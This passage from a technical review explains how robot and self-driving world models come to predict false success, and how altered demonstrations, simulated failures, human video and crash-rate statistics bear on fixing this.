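| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

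The 30.2% figure for LIBERO-Goal comes from the main model, which was also the best of four that the researchers trained separately. The worst reached 43.0% and the average was 37.9%, so roughly half the baseline's optimism remained.

The improvement varied across the six alterations. Ranking rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed at chance for shaking during contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, while false alarms nearly doubled from 35% to 68%. Wrist tilts account for about 70% of the additional false alarms on LIBERO-Goal. The model seems to have learned partly to treat tilted wrists as bad, even when the robot completes the task. But the type of alteration does not explain all of the improvement, because average ranking still rose from 0.537 to 0.714 when the researchers compared successes and failures of the same type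 and severity.

Most of the demonstrations used to create the test set were also in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that were in neither the official data nor the altered runs used for training. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28% to 11%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

The predicted images improved less than the values. On one set of 231 failures, optimism fell from 73% to 28% when measured by value. It fell from 56% to 45% when measured by whether the final predicted image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. For wrist tilts, 82% of the predicted images still looked more like success. The corrected model can therefore assign an action a low value while generating images of it succeeding.

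### Better discrimination or lower values for everything

On LIBERO-10, both models were optimistic about only 2.5% of failures, but they also raised a false alarm for about 99% of successes, and their ranking was at chance level. Discounting may explain the models' low predicted values. LIBERO-10 tasks are long, and if the value target falls by 1% for each remaining step, a correct prediction made 69 or more steps before success is below 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then be a poor indicator of whether the model is predicting success.

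In another test, the researchers labelled every altered run a failure, including the 580 that succeeded. The resulting model had lower optimism than CureWM on the failures used for training (10.3% against 16.9%). But the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147, and the gap on those training examples was only 0.062. On new runs, the gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. The false labels had made the model more pessimistic about successes as well as failures. Assuming that every alteration causes a failure, without running it, would introduce the same kind of false labels.

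The successful altered runs also seem to help by showing which changes are harmless. Optimism was 30% to 43% in the four complete versions of CureWM, and 43% to 49% in two training runs without the successful altered runs. When the researchers replaced them with successful altered runs of other demonstrations, optimism was 45% to 60%. The low end of that range is only two percentage points above the highest result for the complete versions, so the evidence that the successes should come from the same demonstrations is fairly weak.

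### Predictions for a real arm

The researchers ran a hardware test in which a Franka arm picks up a cup and places it elsewhere. They altered 40 demonstrations to produce 140 runs, of which 107 failed. They then fine-tuned Ctrl-World, which predicts video but not a value, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two evaluations, a baseline trained on successes made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failures, and a model trained with CureWM did so for 10. A second model trained with CureWM did so for 12.

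Three volunteers who didn't know which model had made each video judged the 15 failures from the first evaluation. By majority vote, the model wrongly showed success in eight videos before the correction and in none after it. The automatic measure had counted 13 before and six after, so it overstated how often both versions wrongly showed success, but it correctly showed a decrease.

CureWM trained on 145 recordings and the baseline on 31, so part of the improvement could come from having more data. But the baseline was still optimistic about all 15 failures in the first evaluation after the 24 successful altered runs were added to its training data, which suggests that the failed runs accounted for much of the improvement. The automatic measure also requires the model to produce fairly accurate images. If the model's ordinary image errors are larger than the visible difference between success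 and failure, the comparison is meaningless. For this reason, the researchers withdrew an earlier result with a sponge and trained all the models further on the scene before the second cup evaluation.

### Altered demonstrations and policy failures

The researchers compared failures from altered demonstrations with an obvious alternative, retraining on a policy's own failures. They ran a policy for 8,000 episodes on LIBERO-Goal and got 238 failures, 62% of them on two tasks. Altering demonstrations had produced 242 failures in about 800 runs. They took 140 failures from each source, with equal numbers for each task, and trained one model on each set. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful altered runs, for the same number of steps.

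| Failures added | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures of altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Policy failures lowered the values of good and bad actions by similar amounts, while altered demonstrations mostly lowered the values of bad ones. This fits the argument about pairs, because only 69 of the 140 policy failures had a recorded success from the same starting position, and in all 69 the actions differed from those in the success from the first step onward. Each altered run uses the same commands as a success until the intervention, so the later outcome is easier to attribute to the change.

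Policy failures may still be useful training data. The test set was made up of altered demonstrations with the same fault types and severities as the training data, which favours the model trained on altered demonstrations. A test on new policy failures might give a different result. The two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of mistakes, so the shared commands may not be the only reason for the larger gap. The 140 policy failures are also a small sample, and an unusual one because the policy succeeds about 98% of the time.

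Other work has had some success with policy failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, combined failures of partly trained policies with failures from simulator changes, such as noisy commands, moved objects and scripted errors. They first trained a world model to predict the features of future images from successes and failures together. For each successful segment, they then found the most similar-looking failed segment of the same task, close to the moment when the failure began. If d is the distance between the two predicted futures, the pair adds a penalty of

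max(0, 0.7 − d),

so training pushes the two predictions apart until they differ by at least 0.7. Finally, they froze the model and rewarded a policy for actions whose predicted results were close to those of a successful demonstration. The robot doesn't need the world model once the policy has finished training.

The policy's success rates depended on how they had trained the world model:

| World-model training | RoboTwin | RoboTwin with randomised scenes | LIBERO |
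|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Successes and failures, then matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% |

Adding failures helped a little, and training on matched pairs helped more, though some of that gain may have come from the extra training that accompanied the pairs. The experiment pooled the two sources of failure, so it can't show which was more useful. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with seven for each of two existing policies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

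Liu and colleagues also found that a reward can fail even when the world model has trained on failures. Similarity to the goal and ordinary prediction error both distinguished success from failure about as well as chance (0.47 to 0.50), while the distance they trained on matched pairs scored 0.85.

*FACT* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains on failed policy runs in a different way. Its model produces an action, along with a video of the future and an estimate of progress that both depend on the action the robot carried out. When a run fails, the model is not trained to imitate the action, but it still learns what the action led to and learns to lower its estimate of progress. Peng and colleagues report that performance improved as they added failures, and that the model wrongly predicted success less often after bad actions.

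*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) provides similar evidence from two tasks. A policy trained on successful actions and videos of their results watered a plant in 88.7% of trials and folded glasses in 74.0%. Adding videos of failed attempts, again without imitating the failed actions, raised these figures to 90.7% and 77.3%. These studies don't conflict with the CureWM comparison, because they measure how well a policy performs, not how well a model separates good actions from bad ones.

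### Transfer to other mistakes and tasks

Altered demonstrations can't cover every way a robot might fail, so the correction would ideally extend to mistakes missing from the training data. To test this, the CureWM researchers left one type of alteration out of training at a time. Optimism still fell for weak grips and early releases, but it rose from 58% to 70% on one set of wrist tilts and didn't change on one set of shaking failures.

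The correction carried over to some other tasks. Training only on altered LIBERO-Goal demonstrations improved ranking on the Spatial and Object tasks, but not on LIBERO-10. On the real arm, correcting the model for the cup task didn't improve its predictions for picking up a cube among other objects. Training on altered runs of the cube task slightly reduced the model's optimism scores on that task.

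### Effects on control and action selection

Training Cosmos Policy to predict failures better can make its control worse, because it also chooses the robot's actions. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, 5,000 steps of training that included altered grasping runs raised the gap from 0.017 to 0.067. But the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. After 20,000 steps, these scores had recovered to 26 and 29, but the gap had shrunk to 0.034.

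One cause is probably that the model learns to imitate the failed actions. When the researchers removed imitation of failed actions from the objective, as Peng and colleagues do, door closing returned to 30 of 30 after 5,000 steps and drawer opening rose to 20. But the gap also halved, to 0.031. The same change did much less harm on LIBERO-Goal, where the gap fell only from 0.282 to 0.258.

Adding altered drawer and door runs made the model better at detecting failures in those tasks. Its ranking score rose from 0.634 to 0.839, and the robot completed 25 and 26 of 30 attempts. This training set was also larger, so the choice of tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

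The researchers tested whether a model that separates good actions from bad ones also helps a robot choose between them. They sampled several actions and carried out the one with the highest predicted value, but found no statistically clear improvement, possibly because a competent policy's suggestions differ from each other much less than a firm grip differs from a halved one. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that predict the results of their own actions. The sampled actions often included a better choice, but selecting by scores for visual quality, physical consistency and task progress achieved little of the possible improvement.

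*Learning What Actions Change* reports more encouraging results from training a world model directly on how outcomes differ between actions. Five versions of a policy each proposed an action sequence for a simulated arm, and the world model predicted 24 frames for each sequence. The added training seems to have made these predictions more useful for choosing an action.

### Covering a wider range of actions

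CureWM concentrates on a few ways of spoiling a demonstration. WorldEcho, the benchmark introduced in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), covers many more actions. It includes recorded expert actions, expert actions applied from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by learned policies, and samples from the full range of feasible movements. The researchers ran all 1,750 action sequences in RoboTwin to obtain the true result, then compared the path of the robot's hands with the path in each generated video. They gave a fixed penalty to videos in which the robot became blurred, broke apart or disappeared.

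All six models that had trained on expert demonstrations did worse on the other actions. Chen and colleagues then trained each model on a broader mix of actions for the same number of updates. Each model's average error fell, by between 19% and 48%. Since each model's design stayed the same, this is good evidence that the range of actions in the data matters.

Their own model, WorldSync, also trains on pairs of actions from the same starting point. It learns to predict the difference ε − x between random noise ε and the true video x. For two actions A and B with the same noise,

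(ε − x_A) − (ε − x_B) = x_B − x_A.

The noise cancels, so training can compare the difference between the model's two outputs with the true difference between the two videos. CureWM adds both runs to the data but doesn't link them in this way. In a test on ten tasks, a broader range of actions reduced the error from 0.0352 to 0.0264, and training on pairs reduced it to 0.0214. Adding a second objective, predicting how the robot's hands move from the model's internal activity, reduced it to 0.0193.

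On the full benchmark, WorldSync without extra robot pretraining had an error of 0.0234, almost the same as the 0.0237 of a DreamDojo model trained on the broader data. These scores also measure only the robot's movement, so WorldEcho doesn't directly test for hallucinated success.

The effect on policies was larger. Chen and colleagues adapted the procedure of *VLAW* (2026), which alternates between improving the world model and the policy, as *World-VLA-Loop* does. Across four real tasks, policies trained with WorldSync succeeded in 78 of 100 final attempts, compared with 61 for policies trained with an expert-trained Ctrl-World. On one task, collecting pens, training with Ctrl-World lowered the success rate from 72% to 64%, while training with WorldSync raised it to 88%. The two models differ in design and objectives as well as data, so these differences can't all be attributed to the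 broader range of actions.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to generate videos of altered actions instead of running them. To alter an action, the method shifts the final position of the robot's hand in a recorded movement and calculates commands that would take the hand there. There are no real videos of these actions for comparison, so a reward model trained on people's labels for 44,900 videos scores the generated ones. The labels mark visible defects, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. Reinforcement learning then trains the world model to produce videos with fewer predicted defects.

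Human judges found interaction defects in 48.12% of videos of 160 altered test movements before this training and 6.25% afterwards. GE-Sim 2.0, an existing model without this training, had defects in 7.50%, only two more videos. The method needs no new robot runs, but it can correct only mistakes that people can recognise from the video. If a gripper closes on the edge of a cup, videos of the cup rising and of it slipping may both look plausible, and the reward model has no record of which would happen.

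## Teaching failed grasps in simulation

Instead of recording more robot failures, developers can pretrain a world model on a very large amount of ordinary video. People constantly drop, spill and knock things over, and a bottle tips over in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper pushes it. A model that has learned this from video might need only a little robot data, enough to learn how a particular robot's commands move its arm.

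### Physics from human video

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this approach in *DreamDojo*. They trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people working in homes, shops and factories, compared with 350 hours in the robot dataset DROID. By their count, their video shows about 43,000 different objects.

Ordinary video doesn't include motor commands. Gao and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, which the world model receives in place of a command. To adapt the model to a robot, they reset the layer that takes these numbers as input and continued training on that robot's recordings.

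One DreamDojo test used actions that robot datasets usually lack, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing it. Pretraining on the human video raised image accuracy (PSNR) from 20.47 to 20.85 dB, or about 8% less squared error. But pretraining on only the 55 hours from the researchers' own laboratory gave three quarters of that gain, so the other 44,000 hours added little on this test. The benefit was clearer in unfamiliar scenes, where volunteers preferred the physics of the smaller DreamDojo model to that of the model it started from in 62.5% of comparisons.

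In a test with unfamiliar household objects, pretraining on human video improved accuracy only when it included the substitute commands. Accuracy was 19.95 dB with no pretraining, 19.92 dB after pretraining without the commands, and 20.34 dB after pretraining with them.

Gao and colleagues also used DreamDojo to test several versions of a fruit-packing policy. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones, but were often too high. They take this as a sign that the model generates subtle failures poorly, and suggest adding recordings of policies at work to the training data.

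NVIDIA's report *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models with even broader training. The models trained first on 347.7 million video clips, then on 61,300 hours of video with actions. Two thirds of those hours show human hands, and only 5,400 show robots. Even with this breadth, NVIDIA deliberately kept failed episodes in the robot data. It also added simulated collisions, soft materials and robot tasks, because models often struggled with physical interactions in settings that were rare in the video collection.

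A model trained on video can predict some failures well. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts video and also chooses a robot's actions. A review of 20 random failures in familiar scenes found that the model had correctly predicted 19 of them, including one in which the robot never released a block, but had chosen the actions anyway. More examples of failure would probably not have prevented most of these mistakes. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from how the model interpreted the scene, such as mistaking another object for the target.

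### Comparison with a still picture

*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well five pretrained models predict the motion of objects in simulated grasps, about half of which failed. Each model received the first image and the robot's movements, and generated the next 16 frames, or about one second. Zhao and colleagues used a tracking program to follow points on the object and the gripper, and measured how far these points were from their true positions. They compared the models with a copy of the first frame, in which nothing moves.

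The copy had an average object error of 9.38 pixels. The five models' average errors ranged from 8.40 to 9.60 pixels, and DreamDojo and LingBot-VA had larger errors than the copy.

This is weak evidence against DreamDojo's pretraining, though. The robot's commands largely determine where the gripper goes, but DreamDojo's gripper error was 9.54 pixels and LingBot-VA's was 9.63, both slightly worse than the copy's 9.47, so neither model was following the commands. Zhao and colleagues had added inputs for the commands to DreamDojo and set their weights to zero, so the commands could have no effect through these inputs until the model had trained further. Gao and colleagues always adapt DreamDojo to a robot before using it.

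The three Cosmos 3 models had gripper errors between 5.87 and 7.42 pixels, so they did respond to the commands, but their object errors were still 8.40 to 9.07 pixels. In the third of clips where the object moved farthest, Nano's object error was 12.05 pixels, worse than the 10.37 for the copy, in which the objects stay still.

### Altered grasps with exact measurements

To teach models what happens in a bad grasp, Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called Reforge. They planned successful grasps in a simulator, then altered them by shifting the gripper (about 52,000 runs), rotating it (5,700) or closing it at the wrong moment (4,400). The dataset contains 62,125 runs with 96 objects, and they classify 13,577 of the runs as failure-related. Running altered demonstrations on a real arm gives more trustworthy outcomes, but CureWM includes only 140 such runs.

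The simulator also records what a camera can't, including the object's exact position and the force on each fingertip. A contact counts if the force exceeds 0.05 newtons for three readings in a row. Other labels indicate whether the object tilted, moved across the table or slipped after the gripper began to support it.

Zhao and colleagues use these measurements for two additional training signals. The first, Interaction Alignment, adds a second average of the error that covers only the object and its immediate surroundings. This makes up for the average over the whole image, which gives small objects little weight. An error in the smaller region counts in full even if the object fills just 1% of the image.

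The second signal, Surface Correspondence, follows up to 16 points on the object's surface. For each point, a program takes the model's internal description of that spot in the first frame and looks for the closest match in later frames. The simulator provides the correct position, and training reduces the distance between the two. The full objective is

loss = whole-image error + λ₁ × error near the object + λ₂ × tracking error,

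where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added signals. Neither signal slows the model down after training.

Exact positions seem to matter for the tracking signal. In a smaller experiment, Interaction Alignment alone reduced Nano's object error from 7.02 to 6.84 pixels. Adding Surface Correspondence reduced the error further, to 6.59 pixels, when the positions came from the simulator. When a tracking program estimated the positions from the video, the error was 6.87 pixels, no better than with Interaction Alignment alone.

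### Results after training

Zhao and colleagues trained the models on up to 25,600 short segments of the Reforge data, 45% of them failure-related, with both added signals. The average errors, in pixels, were:

| Model | Object, before | Object, after | Gripper, before | Gripper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.52 | 7.42 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 8.63 | 7.06 | 6.32 | 2.59 |
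| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.51 | 5.87 | 2.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.62 | 9.54 | 7.61 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 9.63 | 2.25 |

Edge and Super had a quarter as many training steps as the others. Most of the improvement came from the data. Without the added signals, Nano's object error still fell to 6.81 pixels, and that drop was 88% of the total reduction. The error also fell from 9.86 to 6.41 on nine objects absent from the Reforge training data.

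However, the improvement was not specific to failures. Nano's object error fell by 21% on failure-related clips and by 37% on the others. Much of the gain probably came from adapting to the simulator, the robot and its cameras. One camera is on the robot's wrist, so a stationary object can move across the image, and learning how that camera moves would also reduce the object error. Where objects moved farthest, the trained model's error was 8.65 pixels, only 17% below that of the still picture.

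Another test compared 100 pairs of runs that began with the same image but used different actions. If A and B are the two real videos and Â and B̂ are the predictions, the score is the average over all pixels of

[(B̂ − Â) − (B − A)]².

A model that ignores the action makes the same prediction twice, so it gets the same score as the still picture, 6.06 (in thousandths). Nano scored 7.35 before training, which is worse than a model that ignores the action, and 4.17 afterwards. This is good evidence that Nano learned to use the action, although the score includes the robot's movement as well as the object's.

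DreamDojo's object error rose even though its gripper error fell, possibly because the model started to move objects but often moved them the wrong way. If a cup moves 10 pixels to the left, predicting that it stays in place gives an error of 10, while predicting that it moves 10 pixels to the right gives an error of 20. The training was also brief, with about one hundredth of the examples that Gao and colleagues normally use to adapt DreamDojo to a robot. The result may therefore reflect incomplete adaptation rather than a problem with human video or simulated failures.

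On real video, the gains were smaller. Nano's image accuracy rose from 20.38 to 21.42 dB on DROID recordings, and from 20.80 to 21.48 dB on 100 clips taken from 300 real failures that Zhao and colleagues recorded with ten objects. Within DROID, accuracy rose more for successful episodes (1.34 dB) than for failed ones (0.92 dB). These scores cover the whole image, so they don't show whether the model got better at predicting how real objects move.

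### Mixing successes and failures

A smaller experiment separates the effect of failures from the effect of simulator data in general. Zhao and colleagues trained four copies of Nano on 1,536 segments each. For one copy, every example showed a gripper holding an object. For the other three, failed grasps replaced half of these examples. In some failures the gripper had closed without securing the object, and in others it was still mostly open. The table gives the object error in pixels, with the untrained model for comparison.

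| Training data | Closed-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding | All test clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 | 9.07 |
| Successes only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Successes and closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Successes and open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Successes and both kinds of failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

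Training on simulated successes alone reduced the overall error from 9.07 to 7.70 pixels, about two thirds of the best mixture's improvement, but raised the error on closed-gripper failures from 12.05 to 12.78. Replacing half of the successes with closed-gripper failures lowered that error to 10.48, 18% less than with success-only training.

The model trained only on successes still predicted steadily held objects best, with an error of 7.09 pixels against 7.33 for the mixture that did best overall. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model learns from successes how a grasped object stays in place, and from failures how objects respond to contact. A simpler explanation may be that the mixtures contained half as many examples of holding. Adding failures without removing successes might avoid the loss in accuracy, but this experiment kept the total amount of data fixed.

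Zhao and colleagues also argue that a variety of failures helps. The object errors don't support this, because the mixture with only closed-gripper failures gave lower object errors in every column than the mixture with both kinds. Even on open-gripper failures, it did better than the model trained on them. Including both kinds did give the lowest gripper error. With so little training data and one run for each mixture, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

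### What a simulator gets wrong

The Reforge measurements are exact, but they describe the simulator's physics. Suppose two fingers each press on a 0.3 kg mug with a force of 5 newtons. In a simple model of friction, the mug stays in the grip if

2 × friction coefficient × 5 ≥ 0.3 × 9.8,

which requires a coefficient of at least 0.29. If the simulator uses 0.4 and the real coefficient is 0.25, the simulated mug stays in the gripper and the real one slips. Training on the simulated run would then teach the model to hallucinate success. Randomising friction and mass would add some slips to the data, but a model that can't tell how slippery the mug is would still have to predict a mixture of outcomes.

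Other failures depend much less on friction. A gripper that closes 3 cm to one side of a mug misses it however slippery the mug is. Simulated misses should therefore be more reliable training data than simulated slips. The simulated failures that improved ProWorld's predictions for real robots were misses.

Surface Correspondence also can't teach a model how a soft object, such as a sponge, changes shape when a gripper squeezes it, because it treats every point as fixed to a rigid object. The real test recordings include plush toys and fruit, but Zhao and colleagues report image accuracy for soft and rigid objects combined, so it is unknown whether training on rigid objects helped or harmed predictions for soft ones.

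### Failures generated by a world model

A world model can also generate videos of new failures. In FailureGen, Santhosh and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos 3 Nano on 66 real recordings of a two-armed robot that picks up a reel, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it. They then gave the model the opening image of a successful run and the robot's motion from a failed one, and the model generated a video of what would happen. For example, the motion from a run in which the robot dropped one reel produced a video of a different reel falling onto the table.

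They paired each of 27 failures with two successful runs and generated two videos per pair, 108 in total. Vision-language models labelled the videos and people reviewed them. The final set contained 75 videos of failures, 69 of which showed the intended kind of failure.

Santhosh and colleagues used these videos to train a failure detector, which detected 33 of 36 real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 successful episodes. The best detector trained only on real recordings detected 28 and raised false alarms in five episodes. A detector mainly has to recognise a falling reel, so a video can help train it even if the reel falls too slowly or lands in the wrong place, but a world model trained on that video would learn the wrong physics.

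Training a world model on such videos, which Santhosh and colleagues did not do, would be circular. Suppose a transferred motion would make a real robot drop the reel in 80 of 100 scenes, but the world model shows a drop in only 60. A new model trained on all 100 videos would learn a failure rate of 60%, and one trained only on the videos that show a drop would learn that the motion always fails. Neither dataset contains the true rate, because nobody ran the motion in those scenes. Reviewers can remove a video in which the reel melts into the table, but they may not notice a reel that stays in the gripper when it should have fallen. Running some of the transferred motions on the robot would show how often the original model is wrong.

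Like a world model, a simulator computes outcomes rather than recording real ones. But its errors don't come from a shortage of recorded failures, so it can correct a world model trained on too many successes.

### Human video and failure training together

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, combined human video with training on failures. Starting from Cosmos 3 Nano, they trained on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. They drew the movements of hands and robot arms as simple skeletons so that commands had the same form for people and robots. The model also learned to predict how points in the scene move, after a program subtracted the motion of the person's head-mounted camera.

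In a second stage, they altered the commands from successful robot recordings, for example by reopening the gripper after a grasp. Without running the altered commands, they had the model generate four videos for each one, and training favoured the videos that scored above the average of the four. One part of the score measured whether the robot's motion matched the command. The other part came from a vision-language model's answers to eight yes-or-no questions about whether the video was physically plausible.

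They tested the models on 100 DROID recordings and 100 failed robot runs. Adding human video to the robot data raised image accuracy from 21.4 to 25.0 dB. This gain is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found, although some of it may come from additional training. Adding the prediction of point motion raised accuracy to 25.8 dB, and the failure stage raised it only slightly more, to 26.1 dB. The final model was almost as accurate on failed runs (25.8 dB) as on successful ones (26.3 dB), whereas the original Cosmos 3 model scored 19.3 dB on failed runs and 21.2 dB on successful ones.

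Tu and colleagues then used the final model to estimate the success rates of six policies, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real success rates. The model replayed commands the policies had already given, which is easier than having the policies respond to generated images.

When Tu and colleagues rewarded only physical plausibility, the model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible motion that contradicted the commands. A motionless scene breaks no physical law, so it can score well. Adding a reward for matching the command reduced this problem but, as with DreamTrue, the score can't be used to tell which of two plausible outcomes would really happen. If the gripper reopens slightly, the cup could fall or stay in place with the fingers still touching it. Both outcomes are consistent with the rules, so the model can score well with whichever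 one it already tends to predict.

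## Driving simulators and the crashes that are rarely recorded

Robot arms miss and drop things so often that a laboratory can record hundreds of failures in a day. Cars rarely crash, and nobody can deliberately crash them on public roads to collect training data. Developers of self-driving cars still need world models that predict crashes correctly, because they use simulation to test how a driving policy handles dangerous situations before it encounters them on the road.

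### The rule of three

A dataset without crashes doesn't show that crashes are impossible, but it does limit how common they can be. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of a crash, the chance of recording none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the crash rate after 300 trials without a crash is about 1%, since any higher rate would produce at least one crash more than 95% of the time. By the same equation, a laboratory needs about 3,000 grasps for a 95% chance of recording a slip that happens once in 1,000 grasps.

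In the RAND study *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than this average, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

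At that time, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) said in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

That distance is enough only if nobody dies. A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Such a death counts even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. At 300 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.0 per 100 million miles after no fatal crashes, 1.6 after one and 2.1 after two. *Automated Driving System Safety*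 (2020) proposes a method for up to ten fatal crashes, and points out that earlier mileage estimates relied on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for so few crashes.

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence on less extreme outcomes is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58). *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. But Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and its established cities get little snow, so the record is weaker evidence about the safety of a new version or of driving in a northern winter.

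### A safer fleet records fewer crashes

A world model needs recordings of crashes, but good drivers produce very few. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove over 100 million miles in that time.

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 recordings of crashes with serious injuries. At the average human rate in Waymo's cities, 0.21 such crashes per million miles, a fleet would have to drive 4.8 billion miles, which would take 23 years at 4 million miles a week. At Waymo's own rate, the fleet would have to drive 90 billion miles, which would take more than 400 years, because a policy that drives better has fewer crashes to record.

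The recordings also provide few examples of what happens when the robotaxi itself does something reckless, because many of the 78 crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A world model must predict the consequences of the robotaxi's own reckless driving to expose a bad policy.

### Adding reckless driving from a simulator

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, filled this gap with simulated driving. Their training data came from three sources:

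| Source | Clips | Type of driving | Car's path included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDV | 4 million | Real, from online videos | No |
| NAVSIM | 85,000 | Real, careful | Yes |
| CARLA | 88,000 | Simulated, about half of it hazardous | Yes |

The hazardous clips make up about 1% of all clips, but a quarter of those that include the car's path. In each one, a competent driving program controlled a simulated car for one second before another program took over for four. The other program turned the car off course, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle to hit the vehicle ahead. Each hazard therefore begins in an ordinary situation, as with altered robot demonstrations.

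Yang and colleagues started from CogVideoX, a video generator with 2 billion parameters. They trained it first on the online videos, then on all three sources, with the car's path as an added input. The finished model takes nine frames of video and the car's positions over the next four seconds, and generates video of those four seconds.

They made two changes to help the model learn sudden movements. First, they added a loss that compares how much the predicted and real scenes change between frames, over short and longer intervals. Second, they trained more often on heavily corrupted video, because a model can repair a lightly corrupted frame by averaging the frames around it, without learning how anything moves. This raised the share of examples in the noisier half of the range from 1/2 to 2/3.

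In the table's first test, the models received safe paths from 540 real scenes in a dataset they were not trained on, and the error measures how far the motion in each generated video departs from the requested path. In the second, a world model helped choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. For both versions of ReSim, the predicted videos were scored by a separate network trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults. Vista, an earlier model trained only on real driving, used a score based on its own uncertainty, so its result in the second test also reflects a different scoring method.

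| World model | Path error (lower is better) | Driving score after choosing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video or perfect choice | 0.58 | 94.2 |

Adding simulated driving reduced the path error by 27%, even though the test used only safe paths. In the second test, the two policies scored about 47 each alone, and averaging their planned paths gave 66.8. ReSim kept more than 80% of its improvement over a single policy when its world model was trained without CARLA data.

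The evidence on unsafe paths is weaker. No real recording shows what would have happened if a careful driver had swerved off the road, so Yang and colleagues asked people to compare the generated videos. ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the path. In their examples, Vista did not follow a command to steer off the road, while a version of ReSim trained without simulated data could distort the layout of the scene. The votes are reasonable evidence that ReSim follows the path it is given, but viewers can't tell how fast a car would have spun after hitting a kerb.

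It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the hazards. Removing the CARLA data took out half of the clips with recorded paths, including about 44,000 clips of safe driving. A version trained with the safe CARLA clips but not the reckless ones would have separated the effect of reckless driving from that of having more recorded paths.

Giving the model the car's future path as input creates another problem. In a recorded crash, that path already shows where the car stopped, so the model doesn't have to predict what the impact does to the car. A policy's planned path doesn't include the effects of a collision, so a path planned through a parked van continues on the other side.

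### Events that Waymo's cars have never met

Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model, announced in February, by adapting Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from their own companies' road data, which limits what they can simulate. Genie 3 was trained on an extremely large and varied collection of video, which lets Waymo explore "situations that were never directly observed by our fleet".

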